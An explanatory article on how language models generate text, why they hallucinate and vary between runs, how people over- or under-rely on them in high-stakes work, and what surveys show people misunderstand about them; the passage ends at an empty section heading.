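# Misconceptions about language model reliability and calibrated reliance in high-stakes work

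## What does it mean to rely on a language model the right amount?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned in training. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision. People now use them in law, medicine and other high-stakes work, in which one undetected error can cause serious harm to health, liberty, finances or rights. Their answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to read as smoothly as the right ones, so users must decide whether to accept each one. Researchers call this decision reliance, and they were studying it in cockpits and control rooms long before ChatGPT.

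### How a model produces an answer

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. When a user asks a question, the software splits it into tokens, and a neural network uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "tuna", for example, "sandwich" and "salad" both get a high probability. The software then picks one token, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is, and adds it to the text. It repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete, and never retrieves a finished answer from a store of facts.

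The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable strengths of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the network with selected examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or for answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics and code. Many recent models also generate intermediate steps before the final answer, which has improved their results in mathematics, coding and science.

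Pre-training trains a model to match the way people write, so it favors true statements only to the extent that they are also probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained this way can still hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, even when every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof compares generating valid statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A model that generates only valid statements could also do the sorting, so if sorting mistakes are unavoidable, false output is too. The rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

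A model can't reliably sort correct birthdays from wrong ones, because no pattern connects a name to a date and only one of 365 dates is right for each person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Kalai, one of their group, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

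Falsehoods are not strictly unavoidable, since a program that always printed "I don't know" would never err. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain in the right places, but Kalai and colleagues identify an obstacle in how developers score models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help on those tests. Kalai and colleagues reject the explanation that models produce falsehoods because they generate one word at a time, since human speakers do the same.

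The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds web access and other software to its models. When a system searches, it places text from the pages it finds next to the user's question, and the model continues from there. If that text contains the right birthday, the model's most probable answer is much more likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they also explain why it doesn't eliminate them. Guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing firm, and search does little to prevent miscalculations, such as a wrong count of the letters in a word. The model also still generates the sentence above a link, so the link alone doesn't establish that the page supports the sentence.

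### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated reliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the common definition of overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. For example, a programmer overrelies when she accepts generated code containing a security hole that she has the expertise to find. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have improved the decision. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls appropriate reliance, means accepting output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. People often fail at this, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note, both by overrelying and by underrelying.

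These definitions are awkward to apply because they sort decisions by whether the output was right, which the person deciding does not yet know. That person can instead adopt a procedure. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes one in which doctors form a hypothesis before consulting the system, treat its output as one item of evidence, and verify any disagreement. At the other extreme, doctors anchor their judgement on the output and settle disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez describes these as ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed them as types of clinician.

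### What automation research found

The vocabulary for describing reliance on automation is older than language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three problems: misuse, which is relying on automation too much; disuse, which is neglecting automation that works; and abuse, which is when managers and designers automate a function without regard to its effect on human performance. They observed that false alarms commonly lead to disuse. Suppose a fault occurs on one run in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 5% of the healthy runs. Operators will hear about 50 false alarms for each real one. Ignoring the alarm is a sensible response to that experience, but an operator who does so will still miss the fault.

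*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, collected cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

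They also asked how well a person's trust matches a machine's capability. Trust may be too high or too low overall, or it may have poor resolution, their term for trust that hardly changes while the machine's capability varies a great deal. Poor resolution is a particular risk with a language model, because the same model drafts letters, adds up figures and cites court cases, and it may be better at some of these tasks than others.

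Automation bias is a narrower idea. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and defined it as a mental shortcut in which people follow the machine's cues instead of searching for and weighing the evidence themselves. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

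The study *Automation* gave participants the same events with and without an automated aid and found that having the aid caused the errors of omission, which suggests that such people are not simply careless. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so taking it away is seldom the answer. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, a lapse in monitoring that appears when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and therefore a single remedy (more training), when several mechanisms may be at work.

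Researchers have studied underreliance separately. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own. In the first, 361 participants used application files to forecast how well business students had done. Depending on their group, they first saw the model's results on 15 students, their own results, both or neither. Each then staked a bonus on one forecaster for ten more students.

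The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and therefore make errors, chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, seeing the model's errors lowered people's average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

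Later authors have often overstated this finding as a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) objected that the 2015 experiments concern the effect of seeing an algorithm err, and reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two results are compatible if people are willing to use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same researchers as the 2015 experiments, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

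### Two measures and a worked example

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure reliance by having a person decide alone, see the system's advice, and then decide again. They count only the cases where either the person or the system, but not both, was right at first. Counting every time a person ends up agreeing with a correct system would include people who already had the right answer and so did not rely on the system. The method gives two scores, one for cases where only the system was right at first and one for cases where only the person was.

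- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person adopted the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept to the original answer.

A low score on the first is underreliance, and a low score on the second is overreliance. Take an invented set of 100 cases.

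| Right at first | Cases | What the person then does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | Keeps the shared answer | 63 |
| Only the model | 22 | Switches to the model in 18 | 18 |
| Only the person | 7 | Holds firm in 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 83 |

Relative AI reliance is 18 out of 22, or 82%. Relative self-reliance is 2 out of 7, or 29%. The person alone would have been right in 70 cases and the pair was right in 83, so the advice helped a good deal. But the model alone was right in 85. Someone who picked the right side in every disagreement would have been right in 92.

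The two scores show that this person switches to the model's answer in 82% of disagreements when the model is right and in 71% when it is wrong, so its correctness makes little difference to whether they switch. Measuring only agreement would have hidden this. The person ended up with the model's answer in 81 of the 85 cases where it was right, or 95%, but in 63 of those they had already chosen the right answer. Had the person kept their own answer in 5 of the 7 cases instead of 2, the pair would have reached 86, compared with the model's 85. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for that outcome, in which the pair does better than either member alone.

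Whether it is attainable depends on the model's errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a person can't detect any pattern in them, the best policy is to always follow whichever is better on average, the person or the model. Here that means accepting every answer from the model and scoring 85. Judging case by case does better only when something about the wrong answers lets the person recognize them.

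In their experiment, 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Those who received advice without explanations adopted it in 30% of cases where it would have corrected them, and rejected it in 72% of cases where it would have misled them. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to how people treat a system that is usually right.

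The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds little research on whether such measures are valid across fields. A language model's output is also hard to treat as a single piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a user may accept a model's argument but reject its recommendation, take half a paragraph, or absorb a framing over several turns of conversation. The measures therefore work better for a diagnosis or a yes-or-no legal question than for a draft contract.

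A person could choose better if each answer came with a trustworthy statement of confidence. The quality of these statements depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The model in the example could attach "85%" to all 100 answers and be perfectly calibrated, but the person would learn nothing about which 15 to reject.

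### Why high stakes change the question

So far every error has counted the same, and on that basis 85% beats 83%. The calculation changes when errors carry a penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests of language models that also applies to the people who use them. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses a stated number of points. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50% if the penalty is one point, or above 90% if it is nine.

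Under this scoring, someone who accepts all 100 of the model's answers unchecked gains 70 points (85 minus 15) when the penalty is 1. With the same accuracy and a penalty of 9, they lose 50 points (85 minus 135). An accuracy high enough to justify unchecked use for restaurant suggestions can be too low for drug doses, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than nine right ones do good.

Errors can also differ in kind, even though an average counts them equally. Schemmer and colleagues describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer alone but misses it because of wrong advice. They see a major ethical difference between that error and one in a case the physician could not have solved anyway. The person in the earlier example gave up a right answer for a wrong one five times and ignored a correction four times. If the five errors were unnecessary follow-up scans and the four were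 missed cancers, the underreliance did more harm, and a general warning to trust the model less would have made things worse.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites examples of automation bias that range from false legal accusations to death. Better models will make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining ones to be harder to detect because the output around them will be more convincing. In high-stakes work, a user who has seen 200 good answers in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one, even though it may matter more than the rest.

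## What do people wrongly believe about how language models work?

Whether people check an answer depends partly on where they think it came from. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of the data they released, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% picked the right description, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".

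With four options, people choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing the right description and 44% choosing the database. One-line options measure beliefs only roughly, and some people may have picked "database" because they vaguely thought the program finds things online. But *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information also often assumed that the system searched databases or rephrased online sources.

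The Searchlight poll also asked what "hallucination" means, and 51% knew that it refers to AI making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), but that gap may be noise, since the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

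The question also partly tests whether people know the jargon. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked 1,503 Americans in May 2025, in plain terms, how often generative AI makes mistakes. Of these, 70% said at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers. So most Americans know that chatbots make mistakes, even though few can say how chatbots produce text.

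Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't tell people which tasks to expect them on. In spring 2024, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (*GenAI-101*, 2025) asked 568 US undergraduates how likely a chatbot was to succeed at each of 17 tasks, and compared the estimates with the results of five attempts each by ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini. Most students overestimated the chatbots on more tasks than they underestimated them. For example, 84% thought a chatbot "very likely" to produce five words that each contain two a's, a task on which chatbots of the time usually failed. That result is now out of date, and the balance between over- and underestimates depends on the choice of tasks, some of which the researchers picked because models were known to struggle with them.

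### Does a wrong belief lead to misuse?

These surveys can't show that misunderstanding how chatbots work makes people trust them too much. Someone who thinks ChatGPT consults a database may still check its answers, because databases contain errors too. Trust may also lead to the misunderstanding, since people who have never caught a chatbot in a mistake may come to assume it draws on a reliable source. Rismanchian and colleagues found that students who knew more about generative AI overestimated it less, but they only compared students with one another and didn't test whether teaching them would change their estimates. Among students with equal knowledge, those who used chatbots more overestimated them slightly more.

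The survey evidence comes closest to linking beliefs about retrieval with checking when people explain their own behaviour. Of 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check results at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do. One who did not check trusted the tool "because it has access to the entire internet". Another believed AI tools because their responses come from existing data on the web. Both reasons rest on a belief about retrieval, but people's explanations of their behaviour and reports of how often they check are not always accurate.

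Correcting these beliefs may not be easy either. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 61 non-experts one of two interactive tools for exploring how a model forms its predictions. They could not establish whether one tool taught people more than the other.

### Retrieval, repetition, fluency and confidence

The belief that language models look up stored answers matters most when the answer doesn't exist. A database returns nothing if it has no matching record, but a model can still generate a plausible answer. Someone who thinks the model works like a database will take a detailed reply as evidence that a record exists. A lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a search engine made this mistake and cited nonexistent cases from it in a court filing.

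The belief that language models look up their answers is partly true of today's chatbots, since many of them search the web and retrieve pages. However, *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle designed to teach people about AI, includes a card warning that a chatbot's answer may not match the page it retrieved. Even without search, models can reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, as Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Lin objects to treating the model as a giant lookup table, which encourages people to assume that any output is copied text. An editor who assumes this may look for plagiarism and miss an invented reference.

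Chance usually affects which tokens a language model produces, so the same question can get different answers, and one good answer is only a sample of what the model might have produced. People who believe that the answers come from a script will test a chatbot once and assume that their colleagues will get the same result. When Kelley and colleagues had people mark the phrases they liked and disliked in sample explanations of AI, text about inconsistent results was especially unpopular.

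People also wrongly believe that correcting a chatbot teaches it. Lin explains that the model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. A correction affects the chatbot's answers only while it remains in the text the model is processing, or if the product stores it and inserts it again later. A pharmacist who corrects a dose in one conversation therefore can't assume that the chatbot will get it right in the next.

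Many people probably read a fluent answer as if it must be correct, though few would say they believe this. With human authors this is often reasonable, because writing fluently about kidney disease usually takes some knowledge of it. But a language model can write in a specialist's style and still get the facts wrong. Readers who rely on style will check only what looks odd. Of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. The researchers point out that this fails when the only errors are hard to spot.

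Other users expect the model to know when it is unsure and to say so. They take the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer is reliable, or ask "Are you sure?" and treat the reply as verification. But a model generates the words "I am 99% certain" in the same way as the rest of its answer. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and found that their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

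### Is what is hard for people also hard for models?

A person who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so an employer who has seen them do calculus doesn't need to test their addition. People reason the same way about machines. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

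Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the change could mislead them. For example, Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got that question wrong.

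A better model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may give it all their calculus problems, including the single-variable ones it can't do, while a user of the first model sensibly gives it only arithmetic.

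To test this on real models, the researchers trained a program to imitate the human judgements and scored how well its predictions matched the answers of eight models. If a user assigns probability *b* to the model being right, the score is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where α is the weight on errors. As in the penalty scoring described earlier, a larger α raises the confidence needed to justify using the model. The threshold is α/(1 + α), which is 99% when α is 99.

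GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379), where a much smaller model called Alpaca had the best (0.392). At 99%, errors carry so much weight that the score mainly reflects how doubtful users are about the questions a model gets wrong, and the simulated users were slightly less doubtful about the questions GPT-4 got wrong. The difference is small, though, and comes from simulated users and 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is evidence that a stronger model can mislead people, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

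In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many people got each one wrong. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. The researchers then paid participants to predict either a random person's success or ChatGPT's. Those predicting ChatGPT's success still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found hard, though their predictions fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as predictions for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65). They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

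A second experiment tested what this does to decisions. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or to the AI, and saw after each whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final choice for each of two types of problem:

| Type of problem | Human success | AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which averages 72% if there are equal numbers of each. Giving everything to the AI averages 66%. When the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and came with a humanlike description, 34% of participants gave it everything. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% did so, and the share choosing the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.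 But in this experiment, unlike in the surveys, the researchers changed how people saw the system and observed what they then did.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-4o, on questions with no single right answer. Participants made choices about risk, strategy, waiting for rewards and sharing money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict their own choices, and those with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate.

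How well human difficulty predicts a model's performance depends on the model and the task. Dreyfuss and Raux found zero correlation, but other studies have found a relationship. In *SciPredict*, models did better on the predictions that human experts rated easier, and the experts' ratings predicted accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, also found that models generally did better on items that more people solved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgements had missed.

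Language models can also fail at tasks that most people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 84% of people found the word "illicit" in a word puzzle, while the models missed it 98% of the time. The difficulty of a task for people helps somewhat in predicting where a model will fail, but a user who checks only the hard parts will miss errors like this one.

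### The opposite error

Judging a system by what humans find difficult can also put people off a good one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers users mostly rate as highly useful. All the answers shown were useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install one, or it might recommend baby food. The bizarre mistakes reduced trust 75% more than the reasonable ones. After seeing them, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes. Bizarre answers would be alarming from a human adviser, but Dewey's were no more a sign of general incompetence than its reasonable mistakes.

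How people interpret a strange answer also depends on their experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues in which experienced users saw a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, whereas novices saw it as something the model had done of its own accord and became uneasy about AI in general.

Language models do work by predicting tokens, and some people distrust them as "just autocomplete" for that reason. Lin replies that how a model works doesn't settle what it can do. For example, GeneGPT, which connected an older OpenAI model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

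Estimates of how common blanket distrust is depend on how pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that 27% of Americans think they can hardly ever trust information generated by AI and another 49% think they can trust it only some of the time. The other 21% who trust it most or almost all of the time are about the same share as Quinnipiac University (2025) found a year earlier. But when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens a few days later how much they trust AI to provide accurate information, 47% said a great deal or a fair amount and 19% said not at all.

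Trusting AI information "only some of the time" is reasonable when the tool is sometimes wrong, so the share of the public that rejects it outright is probably closer to a fifth or a quarter than to three-quarters. Low trust doesn't stop people from using AI either, as 51% told Quinnipiac that they use it for research.

People who reject language models outright may be worse off when they have ordinary factual questions. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK election of July 2024 and estimated that 13% had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. In a separate experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) using either a search engine or one of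 three chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. Before and after their research, they rated how much they agreed with true and false statements.

Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, to about the same extent. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner (17.9 minutes against 19.8). A further experiment with 1,711 people found no difference when researchers instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing views.

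Either chatbots or search could still have a modest advantage. The estimated benefit of doing research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends beyond the ±0.05 the researchers had set in advance as negligible. The topics were also ones that newspapers and government websites cover at length. A chatbot that does well on immigration policy may still make up an answer about something that appears only once in its training text.

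## Does a language model give the same answer to the same question?

Two people who type the same question into the same chatbot usually get differently worded answers, and sometimes answers that contradict each other. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly by chance. Some comes from the way companies run models on shared computers. The rest comes from changes to the input or the model that users don't notice.

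### How chance enters an answer

At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how the software turns these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

In this formula *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. The bottom of the fraction adds up the same quantity for every token, so that the probabilities total 100%. Suppose a model has written "Take this tablet with" and only three tokens can come next, with these invented scores:

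| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| water | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| milk | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, "food" covers 0 to 0.665, "water" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "milk" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.70 produces "water". At a temperature of 0.5, "food" covers everything up to 0.867, so the same draw produces "food". Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token but never changes which token that is.

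Small chances of picking a different token add up over a long answer. If the software picked the most likely token 99% of the time, it would do so at every step of a 200-token answer only 13% of the time. And because the model continues from its own words, one different word can change the rest of the answer. Often only the phrasing changes, but the meaning can change too, as when "milk" replaces "water" in instructions to a patient.

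The draws are not truly random, because an algorithm generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same series of draws. Hydari and Iqbal point out that sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, if the model, input, software and arithmetic are also the same. Some commercial services let customers set a seed but may promise only their best effort at repeating an answer.

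### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Setting *T* to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw, so people reasonably expect identical answers, but the answers often differ because the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 (1 followed by 20 zeros) gives 1e20 again, because the 0.1 is rounded off. So (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 equals 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) equals 0.1. Language models often use number formats that round heavily to save memory. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, note that BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 1.00012 as 1.0.

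The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes as requests arrive and finish. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the rounding, so the same question may get slightly different scores at different times.

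The difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead and continued from there.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. They ran the same texts through a small model, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the highest-scoring token at 32,640 steps. The token changed at 62 of them (0.19%). At all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, whereas "food" and "water" in the example above are one point apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

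Even when individual tokens rarely change, most answers can be affected. In the same researchers' tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of a model's answers differed in at least one place when generated in a batch rather than alone. Training the model to separate its top two scores more clearly reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

They also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths. With texts of 512 tokens, one model's scores were the same at every batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps. An engineer who tested only the 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same output for the same input.

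Batch effects also occur above temperature zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities change between runs and found the largest shifts for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. At higher temperatures, the software therefore samples from slightly different probabilities each time. A user who has not set a seed probably won't notice, because random sampling already varies the output.

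### The Thinking Machines experiment and the price of repeatability

Many engineers used to think that answers varied because the processors inside a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, which changes the sums from run to run. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, wrote that he had believed this too.

In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues argued against the common explanation that answers vary because parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. They pointed out that a typical kernel gives the same result when it repeats the same calculation on the same batch. But the batch changes, and the user can't control it.

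*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested whether batch size causes a model's answers to vary by running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to a forum summary with the same title, the standard software produced 80 different completions. The researchers then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 runs produced the same completion. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the variation disappeared when they removed the suspected cause.

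Repeatability slowed the model down, and one task that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the new kernels. Developers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. This mode was 34% slower on average than SGLang's normal mode. In 50 trials of one prompt at varying batch sizes, the normal mode gave three or four different outputs and the repeatable mode gave one.

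Making one user's output repeatable can also slow responses for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. Because all 11 shared a batch, they all had to use the slower kernels, and the server's total output fell by 56%. The researchers suggest that this is why companies mostly reserve repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

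Another option is to calculate with 32-bit numbers, which are rounded much less. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32,640 steps at this precision, though this precision takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

*Vosti* (2026) explains that the rest of the server determines which tokens and stored results reach the kernels, so invariant kernels can't ensure the same answer if that input differs between runs. Stored results are themselves a source of variation.

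### How much does this change accuracy?

Servers save time by storing their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when a later request begins the same way. This is called prompt caching, and most server software does it by default. A cached result may differ slightly from a freshly computed one because the computer added the numbers in a different order.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of caching at temperature zero, with requests sent one at a time so that batching could not interfere. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, carried out 80 multi-step tasks using software tools. With caching off, a second run of all the tasks matched the first on every token in all ten configurations. With caching on and the server at its usual settings, between 9% and 78% of the tasks went differently the second time, depending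 on the configuration.

These models completed too few of the tasks to show whether caching affected success, so the researchers also tested them on school mathematics problems, which the models solved about 90% of the time. In 20 of 1,300 comparisons, caching changed whether the answer was correct, turning 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong. Caching made individual answers less predictable but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. The estimated net gain was 0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +1.15.

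Earlier work by Yuan and colleagues found larger swings in the scores of some models. They ran four models from 2024 and early 2025 at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On problems from a difficult mathematics contest, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. That contest has only 30 problems, so each one moves the score by more than three points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so a small rounding difference has more chances to alter a token, and the altered token can affect more of the text that follows.

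A language model can word its answer differently and still reach the same conclusion. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), researchers reran 50 long outputs from a model on standard kernels. Only one matched token for token, but 41 led to the same verdict. In the same study, a commercial service's wording varied between runs, but its final answers agreed in all 35 pairs. Users who compare two answers should therefore compare the conclusions and supporting facts, since different wording alone is weak evidence of a problem.

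Variation matters more when a model acts as an agent, because the text it generates may be a command. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects "active" customers in one run and "active" or "pending" customers in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different lists of customers.

Agents also make many requests in a row. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that caching changed the output on 3.5% of single mathematics problems for a model at 16-bit precision, and on 37% of multi-step tasks, which took about ten requests each. If each of ten requests had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of tasks would have at least one change. The tasks differed in kind, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap could come from the larger number of requests.

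### Changes that users do not notice or think trivial

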